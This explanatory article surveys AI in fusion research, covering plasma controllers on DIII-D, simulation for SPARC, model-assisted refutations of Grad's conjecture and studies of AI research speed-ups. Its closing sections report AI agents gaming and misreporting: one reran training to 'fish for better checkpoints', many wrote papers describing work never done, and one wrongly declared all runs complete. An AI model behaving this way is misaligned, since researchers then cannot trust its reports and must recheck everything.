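Rothstein and colleagues present these as examples of successful applications and give no overall success rate. The tearing experiment has the most detailed results, reported in *Interpreting AI for Fusion* (Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues, 2025). Its model learned from 6,050 past DIII-D shots, 1,476 of which contained the kind of tearing it was meant to predict. When the predicted risk rose above 10%, one of DIII-D's microwave sources switched its aim to the layer where tearing usually starts. Above 20%, a second source joined it, and so on.

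In a reference shot without this control, the plasma tore after 2.7 seconds, about 0.4 seconds after the model had predicted it. A later shot used the same settings, except that the control re-aimed the microwaves when the risk rose, and the plasma didn't tear.

The reported success rate of 82% is the share of shots that the model predicted correctly, nine out of 11, not the share of instabilities avoided. The nine successes include three shots in which the plasma tore as predicted, and two in which extra heating kept it stable anyway. The researchers identify three shots in which re-aiming the microwaves prevented tearing that the model had predicted. The two failures came at a lower plasma current, where a different instability set off the tearing, and the model had no measurements that would have revealed it. With so few shots, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about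 50% to 95%.

In tests on stored data, most of the model's correct warnings came more than half a second before tearing began. For the experiment, gHale gives a lower figure of about 200 milliseconds, roughly the time it takes to redirect the microwaves and change the plasma. Even that is an improvement, because conventional controllers react only after tearing has begun.

PACMAN has some limits that would matter more in a power plant. It is too slow to stop the fastest vertical drifts, which other controllers have to handle. If two of its controllers send conflicting commands, it cancels both, and if an essential sensor fails, the controller that needs it does nothing. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad command. PACMAN's clearest practical benefit may be that it speeds up development. According to gHale, installing the first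 model took months and the second took a couple of days.

A newer experiment on DIII-D shows that differences between training and a real shot can still hurt a controller's performance. *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (Sonker, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes controllers trained on a simulator that had learned from about 16,000 past shots. The measurements in those records are smoother than live ones because physicists clean them up afterwards, so the team built a second network to make the training data look like live data. In simulated tests with live-style data, this cut the penalty score for controlling the plasma's rotation from 1,032 to 405, where zero would be perfect.

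They then tried the method in two real shots. The typical error was about 20% of the target for rotation and 52% for electron temperature. In the second case the temperature was already climbing steeply when the controller took over, and on average the plasma stayed too hot. Sonker and colleagues describe the shots as demonstrations and note that time on DIII-D is scarce, which is one reason sample sizes in this field are small.

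### Planning SPARC's shots before it runs

In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced a research partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the company building SPARC. Google is also an investor in the company. Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025) reports that the partnership formalised joint work that had begun four years earlier. Much of the work uses TORAX, an open-source simulator that DeepMind released in 2024.

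TORAX treats the plasma as a set of nested layers and calculates how conditions change over time from the centre to the edge. It uses four linked equations, which cover the heat of the nuclei and of the electrons, the movement of particles and the spread of the electric current (Citrin, Goodfellow and colleagues, *TORAX*, 2024). Turbulence carries much of the heat outwards and is the hardest part to calculate. TORAX can get the effects of turbulence from a separate model, such as a neural network that imitates a slower physics code.

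TORAX is also differentiable, so it can calculate how a small change in an input, such as the heating power, would alter the result. An optimiser can then move towards better settings without trying each one in turn. Citrin and colleagues found that TORAX agreed with RAPTOR, an established simulator. This is a useful check on the programming, but both codes could be wrong about a real plasma in the same way.

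A program can search for an operating plan by choosing the coil currents, fuelling and heating for a shot and using TORAX to simulate the result. The program then scores the result, for example by how much fusion power the machine produces within its limits, and tries again. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) describes doing this with reinforcement learning or with AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve programs. The company expects to run millions of virtual experiments before SPARC starts.

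A second part of the work is about controlling the machine while it runs. At full power, SPARC's exhaust heat will fall on a small area of wall, and one way to protect the wall is to move the exhaust back and forth with magnets. DeepMind is investigating whether reinforcement learning can control this movement while keeping the fusion power high.

The partners haven't yet quantified the benefit. A manager at Commonwealth Fusion Systems says TORAX saved "countless hours" in setting up simulations, and the company says TORAX replaced a mix of programs written in different languages. Neither announcement includes an estimate of how much fusion power the search could add or how much sooner SPARC might reach its goals. Nobody can test the plans on SPARC until it runs.

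Adishchev and colleagues at the company Next Step Fusion describe a similar exercise in more detail for EAST, a Chinese tokamak. Their controller had to start with a small plasma touching the wall, enlarge it, move it off the wall and hold it there. In 1,024 simulated attempts with different targets, the plasma came off the wall in 86% and stayed off until the end in 58%. For the highest third of current targets, only 28% lasted to the end. The team believes many of those targets were impossible without extra heating. If so, the failures help map the machine's limits, but the results don't show which failures came from impossible targets and which from a weak controller.

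General-purpose models can also use these tools. *EurekaBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can make scientific discoveries, includes problems in which an agent chooses the magnetic geometry, heating and other inputs for TORAX and studies the resulting plasma. One of these problems concerns ARC, the power plant planned to follow SPARC.

### From today's tokamaks to a burning plasma

Every controller that has run on a real plasma has done so on an existing research machine, and most of the DIII-D work relied on thousands of earlier shots. SPARC and ITER have no earlier shots. They also couldn't safely build up a comparable record of failures, if Seo and colleagues are right about the damage a few disruptions could do.

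Their plasmas will behave differently too. On DIII-D, nearly all the heat comes from equipment that the controller can turn down. At a gain of 10, that equipment supplies only a third of the heat, so turning it down by 30% would at first remove only 10% of the total. The fusion heating would also change as the plasma cooled. However, a larger plasma loses its heat more slowly, which gives a controller more time to correct its temperature.

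A control method can work on more than one machine. The US Department of Energy's *Controller with Integrated Machine Learning Tweaks Fusion Plasmas in Real Time* (2024) describes a system that prevented bursts from the plasma's edge on both DIII-D and KSTAR, a South Korean tokamak. Moving a trained model to a new machine without new data is harder. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) tests a model that predicts how fast a plasma's vertical drift will grow. When trained only on data from Alcator C-Mod, an older American tokamak, the model had an average error of 18.7 per second on simulated SPARC plasmas. It gave only order-of-magnitude estimates, which are too rough for running SPARC near its limits. Adding simulated SPARC data to the training reduced the error to 8.1 per second.

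Developers have several replies. One is to train the controller on simulations of the future machine and make sure it doesn't depend on any single theory of the plasma. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, 2026) did this with TORAX for a plasma the size of ITER's, including the heat from fusion. The controller adjusted the plasma's current, heating and height to reach targets for its stored energy and for a measure of its magnetic stability. It came within 5% of both targets in 85 of 100 tests. When the researchers switched to different models of turbulence, and changed the density and heating as well, the typical error was still about 4% to 5%.

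This is encouraging, but the second test still took place in a simulator, and all the available models could be wrong about a burning plasma in the same way. The controller also depends on accurate sensors. When Choi and colleagues added a false 50 megajoules to the energy reading, the controller brought the reading back to the target of 270 megajoules, leaving the true energy roughly 50 megajoules too low. Any feedback controller would do much the same unless it had another way to detect the fault.

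Researchers are trying a related approach to predicting disruptions. *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation* (2026) proposes training a predictor on artificial sensor data for a machine that has not yet run. The method relies on the idea that the warning signs of a disruption follow the same physical patterns in every machine, even though the sensors differ.

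Starting gently and learning from the new machine seems the most convincing reply. Choi and colleagues suggest beginning where the controller has plenty of room to adjust, then moving towards the limits. DeepMind similarly intends to revise its SPARC plans once the first data arrive, and PACMAN's quick installation of new models would suit this approach. Working this way should allow AI control to spread to SPARC without physicists having to trust it before it has been tested there. But the pace will depend on how many shots the machine can run and how quickly physicists are willing to raise the power.

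In a power plant, neutrons also damage sensors and equipment near the plasma. Orlov, Clark and colleagues (2026) expect power plants to have far fewer sensors than research tokamaks, and favour microwave instruments that can sit away from the worst radiation. *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, 2026) describes work on controllers that keep operating when hardware fails. Such failures are common even on DIII-D, but Sonker and colleagues had not yet included them in their training.

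None of these experiments raised the record for scientific gain. Better control matters more for running a plant reliably for years, because each avoided disruption could prevent a long repair. AI looks likely to help there, but a tokamak with a perfectly steady plasma could still fail as a power plant if its wall wore out too quickly.

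## What has AI contributed to fusion theory and reactor design?

Specialised models steer plasmas, but general-purpose models have recently done more for fusion theory. In 2026 they helped mathematicians and physicists refute a 1967 conjecture about magnetic fields. The case is unusually informative because most of the researchers recorded what they did themselves and what they left to AI. Reactor design still relies mostly on specialised AI, which engineers use to search possible shapes and to imitate slow simulations.

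### Force balance and Grad's conjecture

A hot plasma pushes outwards, and in a magnetic machine the field has to push back equally hard at every point. Physicists write this condition as

(curl B) × B = grad p

where B is the magnetic field and p is the pressure of the plasma. Grad p, the gradient, gives the direction in which the pressure rises and how steeply. Curl B measures how the field circulates around a point and is proportional to the electric current there. A current that crosses a magnetic field feels a force at right angles to both, so the left side is the magnetic force and the right side is the pressure it has to balance. The field must also satisfy div B = 0, which means that field lines never begin or end.

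Because the magnetic force is at right angles to the field, the pressure can't change along a field line. Each line therefore stays on a surface of constant pressure. In a good magnetic trap, these surfaces are nested like the layers of an onion and keep heat in. The pressure is highest on the magnetic axis, a closed curve in the middle.

A tokamak has the same cross-section all the way around the ring, which reduces the problem to two dimensions, where physicists have had exact solutions for decades. A stellarator lacks this symmetry, and in 1967 the mathematician Harold Grad called it "very unlikely" that smooth solutions existed in general without such symmetry. By 1985 he was saying that, apart from the known symmetric cases, there were "no families of solutions depending smoothly on a parameter".

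His reason concerned field lines that close on themselves. A line's rotational transform is the number of turns it makes the short way around its surface for each turn the long way. If that number is a fraction such as 3/2, the line returns to its starting point. A point moving at a speed equal to the field strength must take the same time to complete every closed line on a given surface, or the current needed for force balance becomes infinite. In a tokamak the times agree automatically, because each closed line on a surface is a rotated copy of the others.

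Without symmetry, they may not agree. If the rotational transform changes gradually from one surface to the next, there is a surface with closed lines between any two others, just as there is a fraction between any two numbers. Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor (2026), in *Counterexamples to Grad's Conjecture*, explain that this seemed to force the pressure to flatten at every surface with closed lines, which would rule out a smooth profile.

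The question matters for stellarators because VMEC and DESC, two codes that designers use, assume nested surfaces and look for the field that comes closest to force balance. If Grad was right, the codes were approximating an equilibrium that didn't exist. Engineers built Wendelstein 7-X without waiting for a proof, and it works, so the conjecture was more a gap in the theory than an obstacle to building machines.

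Mathematicians had partial answers before 2026. In 1970 Dietrich Lortz proved that smooth solutions with only mirror symmetry exist, but their rotational transform was zero, which makes them useless for confinement. Others let the pressure jump in steps or worked with an infinitely long, straight plasma.

### The first refutation

Gómez-Serrano and colleagues submitted their refutation on 21 September 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *Gemini 4協助擴展核融合磁場解，讓模擬程式多了驗算基準* (林, 2026). They started from an exact solution of the straight kind, whose oval cross-section turns back and forth along its length, and bent it into a ring. If the ring has a very large number N of identical segments, each segment is almost straight, so the old solution is almost right. A sequence of ever smaller corrections then makes it exact. Most of the nearly 150-page paper is spent showing that those corrections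 can always be found. The resulting plasma looks the same after one Nth of a full turn and has no other symmetry, which the conjecture does not allow.

The three mathematicians set up the problem in July and wrote a detailed roadmap for the proof. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 then filled in technical details, helped with calculations and gave feedback where the roadmap lacked detail. Under continuous guidance, the same models wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 helped finish the Lean version and proofread the paper, but contributed no mathematics.

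A Lean check rules out gaps in the logic, but a person still has to confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the intended one. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues match the two definition by definition in the last section of their paper, and they also checked the proofs themselves. People supplied the strategy, and models did much of the work of carrying it out, in under three months. Nobody knows how long the same proof would have taken without AI.

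Nobody would build a machine with this field, because its lines circle the plasma only the short way and the field vanishes on the magnetic axis.

### Stretching a symmetric solution

Matt Landreman, a stellarator physicist at the University of Maryland, submitted a very different refutation one day later. *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces* (Landreman, 2026) gives the field and pressure as explicit formulas that fit on a few lines. (MHD, or magnetohydrodynamics, treats a plasma as an electrically conducting fluid.) Landreman used GPT-6 Astra Pro to find the solutions and draft parts of the manuscript, then confirmed every equation by hand. The paper does not record which ideas came from the model.

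The first of its two families starts from a symmetric field, B₀, of a type that the Soviet physicist Solov'ev published in 1968. This field has an unusual property. Anyone who followed one of its lines at a speed equal to the field strength would accelerate back towards the centre, as if on springs:

acceleration = −(x, y, 4z)

The two horizontal springs have strength 1 and the vertical one has strength 4, so the traveller swings once per lap in x and y and twice in z.

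Now stretch the whole picture by a factor a in the x direction and squeeze it by a factor b in the y direction. A spring takes the same time to complete a large swing as a small one, so the stretched path is still one that the same springs would produce. The new field is

B(x, y, z) = A B₀(x/a, y/b, z)

where A multiplies the field's x component by a and its y component by b. Stretching along fixed directions also leaves div B at zero.

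Force balance then follows from a standard identity, in which the magnetic force equals the acceleration above minus the gradient of B²/2:

(curl B) × B = −grad[(x² + y² + 4z²)/2] − grad(B²/2)

Both terms on the right are gradients. Force balance therefore holds if the pressure is

p = constant − (x² + y² + 4z²)/2 − B²/2

This trick fails for most tokamak fields because the magnetic force after stretching is no longer a gradient, so no pressure could balance it.

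Landreman sets a = √(1 + ε) and b = √(1 − ε), with ε between 0 and 1. At ε = 0 the field is symmetric. At ε = 0.5 it is 22% longer in one direction and 29% shorter in the other. The magnetic axis then follows a ring of radius 0.87, rising and dipping by 0.25 twice per lap.

The springs also explain how this solution gets past Grad's obstacle. Every line closes after one lap, and every lap takes the same time. Landreman's second family is a harder test because its rotational transform varies, so closed lines and lines that never close sit on neighbouring surfaces, which is the situation that worried Grad. The times still agree on every surface with closed lines. Issan, Citrin and colleagues (2026) confirmed this for a broader version of the family in *Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry*.

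The argument for the first family takes about a page and starts from a field that physicists had known since 1968, which suggests that the solution was more overlooked than difficult. Finding overlooked combinations of known ideas is valuable, and fusion theory may well contain more of them.

### Gemini's part, and the headlines

One question Landreman left open was whether similar formulas exist without stellarator symmetry. A field with that symmetry looks the same, apart from a change of sign, after a half-turn about a horizontal axis. Many codes use the symmetry to halve the number of quantities they calculate, so programmers need examples without it to test the rest of the code.

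Issan and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that included Landreman, gave his paper and a list of its open questions to a small group of Gemini 4 agents. The agents produced promising candidates within hours. The solution for the first family adds a term that makes the top and bottom of Solov'ev's field differ, then stretches the field as before. The solution for the second allows a constant to be complex, where Landreman had assumed it was real. The researchers chose the problem, steered the agents, ran several rounds of adversarial review and rederived every result themselves. Gemini 4 Argon, a version of the model, also wrote checking code and drafted parts of the paper.

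Some headlines credited Gemini with much more. A TechRadar headline for Udinmwen (2026), *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors*, credited Gemini 4 Argon with shattering a 59-year-old conjecture in a few hours. In Spain, Qué! made the same claim in *Gemini 4 Argon tumba en horas una conjetura de fusión nuclear intacta* (2026).

Both are wrong about the refutation. Researchers using models from OpenAI and Anthropic had already refuted the conjecture in September, and the Gemini paper credits both earlier results. The "hours" measure how long promising candidates took to appear and exclude the time spent checking them. The 59 years is the conjecture's age, which is a poor measure of how much work people had put into it.

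The October paper is still good evidence that agents can extend a new result within hours if experts choose the question and check the answer. Toby Ord's doubt about whether AI can ask powerful questions remains, because people chose the problem in both the first refutation and the Gemini work.

### What the solutions are good for

Programmers can check their codes against the new formulas, which are exact solutions. This check reveals errors that a comparison between two codes, like the TORAX team's, can miss because both codes share them. It tests only whether a code solves its equations correctly, though, and a real plasma may not obey those equations.

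Landreman also finds it "reassuring" that strongly asymmetric fields with perfect surfaces exist in principle. This modest claim is appropriate, since none of these papers includes a design for a reactor or for the coils that would produce the field.

A plasma in force balance can also be unstable, like a pencil standing on its point. *Non-axisymmetric MHD equilibria with an arbitrary number of field periods* (Issan, José and colleagues, November 2026) presents three more families of solutions, again found with Gemini 4 agents. Their plasmas can have any number of repeating segments, which brings them closer to real stellarators (Wendelstein 7-X has five). But the paper also proves that all three families are unstable. Neighbouring bundles of field lines can swap places and release energy, so a small disturbance would grow.

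Other November papers extended the mathematics. De Lacy and Sato (2026), in *An Analytic Toroidal MHD Equilibrium with Trivial Euclidean Symmetry Group*, used GPT-6 Astra Ultra to help find a solution with no symmetry. Enciso, Peñafiel-Tomás and Peralta-Salas (2026), in *Counterexamples to Grad's Conjecture of Any Knot Type*, constructed solutions in which the plasma itself forms a knot. These results refute most of the original conjecture, but they have no obvious use in a power plant.

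Bhattacharjee, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) came closest to the physics of confinement in *Exact analytic anisotropic three-dimensional equilibria with nested magnetic surfaces, confined drift orbits*. They studied plasmas whose pressure along the magnetic field differs from the pressure across it, as can happen when particle beams heat a plasma. They proved that their solutions are stable in one fluid model, with the plasma's edge held fixed, as long as the pressure across the field is no more than about 3.8 times the pressure along it. Whether the solutions are stable against general electromagnetic disturbances is still an open question.

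They also looked at whether particles stay confined. In one example, trapped particles had closed drift paths at all 32 settings tested, so these particles would not wander out. In another, none of the 36 cases mapped showed such paths. The pressure in these solutions does not fall to zero at the edge, so something would have to hold the edge in place. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex helped with derivations, checks and drafting, while the physicists chose the questions and examples.

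Another theoretical result from the same month has more immediate consequences for a real machine. Physicists have known since 1982 that a plasma suddenly holds its heat better once the heating passes a threshold, but they could not reliably predict that threshold. Lee (2026), in *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma*, describes a model from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne that can. Lee doesn't mention AI in describing the team's method, which was to run simulations, write a mathematical model of what they saw and compare it with tokamak experiments.

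The model predicts a threshold of at least 43 megawatts for ITER, which should have 73 available, and at least 26 megawatts for SPARC, which is expected to have 25. Fusion reactions and the current in the plasma also supply some heat, so the shortfall may not matter, but SPARC's operators will want to know about it. Refuting Grad's conjecture has no obvious practical consequence of this kind.

### Searching for stellarator shapes

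A magnetic field with perfect surfaces can still leak particles. A tokamak's symmetry keeps each particle close to its surface, but in an ordinary stellarator some particles bounce back and forth between regions of strong field and gradually drift outwards. Designers can greatly reduce this leakage by shaping the field so that the drifts cancel over each bounce. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that experiments on an optimised stellarator have already shown the benefit.

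To find such a shape, a program describes the outer surface of the plasma with a few dozen numbers, calculates the field inside, and scores the result for properties such as particle confinement and stability. It then adjusts the numbers and tries again, often thousands of times. Even a shape that scores well may need coils too contorted to build.

This problem suits AI better than most in fusion, but researchers long lacked a large public dataset for training models. In 2025 a team led by the German company Proxima Fusion released one called ConStellaration. It contains more than 150,000 plasma shapes, each with its calculated magnetic field and scores. The shapes are quasi-isodynamic, meaning that the bounce drifts nearly cancel and the plasma drives little current of its own.

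ConStellaration also sets three design problems. The easiest involves only the geometry of the plasma. The next is to design a stellarator that is simple to build, and the hardest is to find a range of stable designs that trade compactness against simpler coils. The team showed that models trained on the data could generate new shapes that met a set of design constraints, without running the physics code during the search.

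That is useful for exploring, but the constraints are much looser than a power plant's. The dataset comes entirely from simulations. It estimates how simple the coils could be from properties of the field, without designing any coils, and it leaves out turbulence. A model trained on it can improve its score without its designs getting any closer to a working machine.

### Learned approximations of slow simulations

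Many design calculations are too slow to repeat thousands of times. Researchers can run the slow code on a large set of examples and train a neural network to predict its output. The network then gives an approximate answer almost immediately.

In 2020 Karel van de Plassche, Jonathan Citrin and colleagues trained a neural network on 300 million calculations from QuaLiKiz, a code that estimates how much heat and how many particles turbulence carries out of a tokamak plasma. With the network in place of QuaLiKiz, simulations that had taken hours took tens of seconds, and the predicted temperatures and densities differed from the original code's by about 1% to 15%. QuaLiKiz is itself a simplified model of turbulence, so the network reproduces its errors and adds some of its own.

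More recently, AI has sped up a calculation that helps protect SPARC's wall. Some parts of the wall shade others from the plasma's heat, and engineers need to know where the shadows fall. A conventional code takes around half an hour per case. In 2025, researchers at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and their partners trained a neural network on about 1,000 such cases for one part of the exhaust system, and it gives an answer in milliseconds. Running the training cases one after another would have taken about 500 hours, so the network saves computing time only if engineers need more than about 1,000 further answers, which they easily might in a design search.

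### Weak comparisons

Claims of large speed-ups warrant caution. In 2024 the Princeton plasma physicists Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim published a systematic review of machine learning for solving the equations of fluids and related systems, including plasmas. Of the 76 papers they found claiming that a machine-learning method beat a standard one, 60 (79%) had used a weak standard method for the comparison. They also found signs that researchers underreport unfavourable results.

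McGreivy and Hakim argue that a fair test should compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and use an efficient standard method. To see how much matching accuracy can matter, suppose a standard solver's error grows with the square of the grid spacing. In three dimensions plus time, making the grid ten times coarser would raise the error a hundredfold but cut the work by a factor of 10,000.

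| Method | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard solver, fine grid | 0.01% | 100 s |
| Neural network | 1% | 0.1 s |
| Standard solver, grid ten times coarser | 1% | 0.01 s |

The network is 1,000 times faster than the solver on the fine grid, but ten times slower than the solver on a coarse grid that matches the network's accuracy. Real solvers don't always perform this well on coarse grids, especially when simulating turbulence, but a paper that omits the equal-accuracy comparison can't show that its method is better.

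Developers can reply that many networks in fusion repeat the same kind of calculation inside a larger program, so the work of training is spread over millions of uses. This is a good argument for the turbulence network, which was at least 1,000 times faster than the code it imitates. But the network still needs a fair test, because a simpler formula or a table of stored results might also be accurate to within 15%.

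Designers can also use a network only to narrow the search, and then run the trusted code on the best candidates. Most of the network's mistakes would then waste time without spoiling the final design. But if the network wrongly rejected a good design, nobody would check it.

Practice has improved in some places since the review. The ConStellaration team published reference code and strong conventional results for each of its three problems, so researchers can compare new learned methods with a strong baseline. Some claims concern accuracy as well as speed. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues mention neural networks that satisfy force balance in a three-dimensional stellarator more closely than conventional solvers do. Researchers can test such claims against the exact solutions of 2026 by measuring how far each method's field is from the true one and how long the method took to compute it.

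General-purpose models may also make conventional solvers more competitive with learned approximations, because the same coding agents that help physicists derive solutions can help them speed up those solvers. Some of AI's contribution to reactor design would then come from ordinary programs that contain no machine learning.

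## How much does AI speed up research as a whole?

AI has helped fusion researchers with derivations, simulation codes and plasma controllers, but none of those cases shows how much sooner a whole research project would finish. The best evidence on that comes from other fields, where AI has done best when researchers could easily check its results.

AI is more useful for research when a computer can check its answers quickly, for two reasons. First, a model that is right once in a hundred attempts is still useful if a computer can discard the other ninety-nine overnight, but nearly useless if each attempt takes a year to test in a laboratory. Second, developers can train models on tasks that a program can score, so models tend to improve fastest at those tasks.

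### When a computer can check the answer

In autumn 2026, AI settled several famous problems in mathematics and computer science. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge guided the approach but said that Claude was far ahead by the end. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The communities that maintain the Lean language and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the next day.

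In October, OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is the existence half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but objected that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the human work behind it.

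OpenAI's AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Anthropic published its own refutation and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. According to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's release.

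These results strongly support the premise that AI can match top researchers, at least on well-posed problems. But they don't show how much AI speeds up research because, as with Grad's conjecture, nobody knows how long people would have taken without it. Mathematics is also unusual because nearly all the work is thinking and checking.

Progress on shorter tasks is easier to measure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate models' time horizons. A model with a one-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. But a model that succeeds half the time is much more useful when a program can pick out its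 failures than when an expert has to find them.

### When a laboratory has to check it

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 models could design new proteins, which had usually been a job for specialised models. In laboratory tests, about 11% of the designs attached to their intended targets, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*. Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test.

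A success rate of 11% is useful because a laboratory can test many proteins at once. If every design had the same independent chance of working, testing 20 of them would give about a 90% chance of at least one success, though a protein that attaches to its target is only a starting point for a drug. The same rate would be far too low for choosing the design of a billion-dollar tokamak, because each failure would be so expensive.

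Fast experiments can also mislead if the results aren't checked well. In 2023 the team behind the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new inorganic compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. Software proposed the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and more software identified the products from X-ray measurements.

Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They argued that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with a disordered arrangement of atoms, which the software had misclassified as new, ordered ones. The A-Lab team conceded that a person could have analysed the X-ray data better, but defended the work as a demonstration of an autonomous laboratory. The robots worked quickly, but it's doubtful how many discoveries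 they produced.

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student, reported that AI had helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials. This much-cited number deserves no weight, because MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data.

### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

When experiments are slow or expensive, choosing good ones matters as much as running them quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the ability to choose experiments separately from coding ability. A model acted as the researcher on eight open-ended problems in AI, such as selecting training data. It described each experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent ran it and reported the results, with a total budget of 40 hours on one high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same agent and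 budget, and the best human attempt at each problem set the standard.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It needed about 17 hours of computing where the expert needed about 40, and the whole run cost about a thirtieth as much. The efficiency with which leading models reach a good answer has doubled every three months since December 2025. But the quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

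Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems because they are easy to score, usually in under ten minutes. When they hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to be confident about the size of the drop. But real research rarely comes with a reliable score, so the 2.3 figure is probably too high for most research.

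They also used a model to sort 540 of the AI submissions by novelty. Most tuned or combined known methods, some modified them, and none contained a newly invented component. The human experts hadn't invented one either, which makes this a weaker criticism of AI.

Choosing which problem to work on is a different skill. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to judge pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared their answers with experienced researchers' preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for a coin toss. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

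*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models could invent a useful method from scratch. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Each had to find a way of training AI that worked as well as a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

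After an adjustment for how much its version slowed down training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both inflated their reported results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

Two newer models failed to match the paper even though they had probably seen it during training. This suggests that part of the difficulty was carrying out the idea, not just coming up with it. Owen and Bye's test covers only one invention, though, and they add that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

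### Whole research projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers had spent months on the same questions. They graded the agents' results as they would a conference submission and gave overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

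The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first proposed research directions were close to the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours. When AI reviewers found serious problems in the drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both agents finished with more than half of the model budget unused.

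The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a tiny sample. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with a different model and different agent software, and saw nearly all of the same failures.

A larger test, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to fusion. Ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions that a publishable result would have to meet. All 15 problems need only a computer, and three involve plasmas. One of these is to find where a standard theory stops predicting how crossing laser beams exchange energy in a magnetised plasma. Beams also exchange energy in laser fusion, which can make the implosion uneven.

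Nine agents attempted every problem, with no time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper didn't match its code, its numbers contradicted the records, or it described work the agent had never done. In one case, Claude Fable 5 left four planned runs out of its schedule. It then checked its work against that schedule and concluded that all 41 runs were complete.

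The score of zero understates how well the agents did. A paper had to pass every item on the list, including paperwork such as a dated plan, and 128 of the 135 papers fell short on required files or records. But 52 met the scientific targets. No human scientist attempted the same problems. GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and one of the nine contestants.

The integrity failures are harder to excuse, because a scientist who can't trust an agent's paper has to check it line by line, which uses up some of the time the agent saved. Newer models do better on the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed it on 11 papers, up from six for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed on four, up from none for Opus 5.

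### Companies and published science

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI models on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The best models scored 65% on average. In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that those two models and four others still fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

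AI could make an organisation much faster even if it helps with only some of the work. Software offers good evidence on this, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article. Downloads didn't rise to match. The 30% is the better guide to useful output, because releases are closer than lines of code to what users want. That gain could still grow as firms reorganise their work around AI, which might take several years.

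AI companies have the strongest incentive to speed up research and the earliest access to new models. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development. Decrypt, a technology news site, reported that Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

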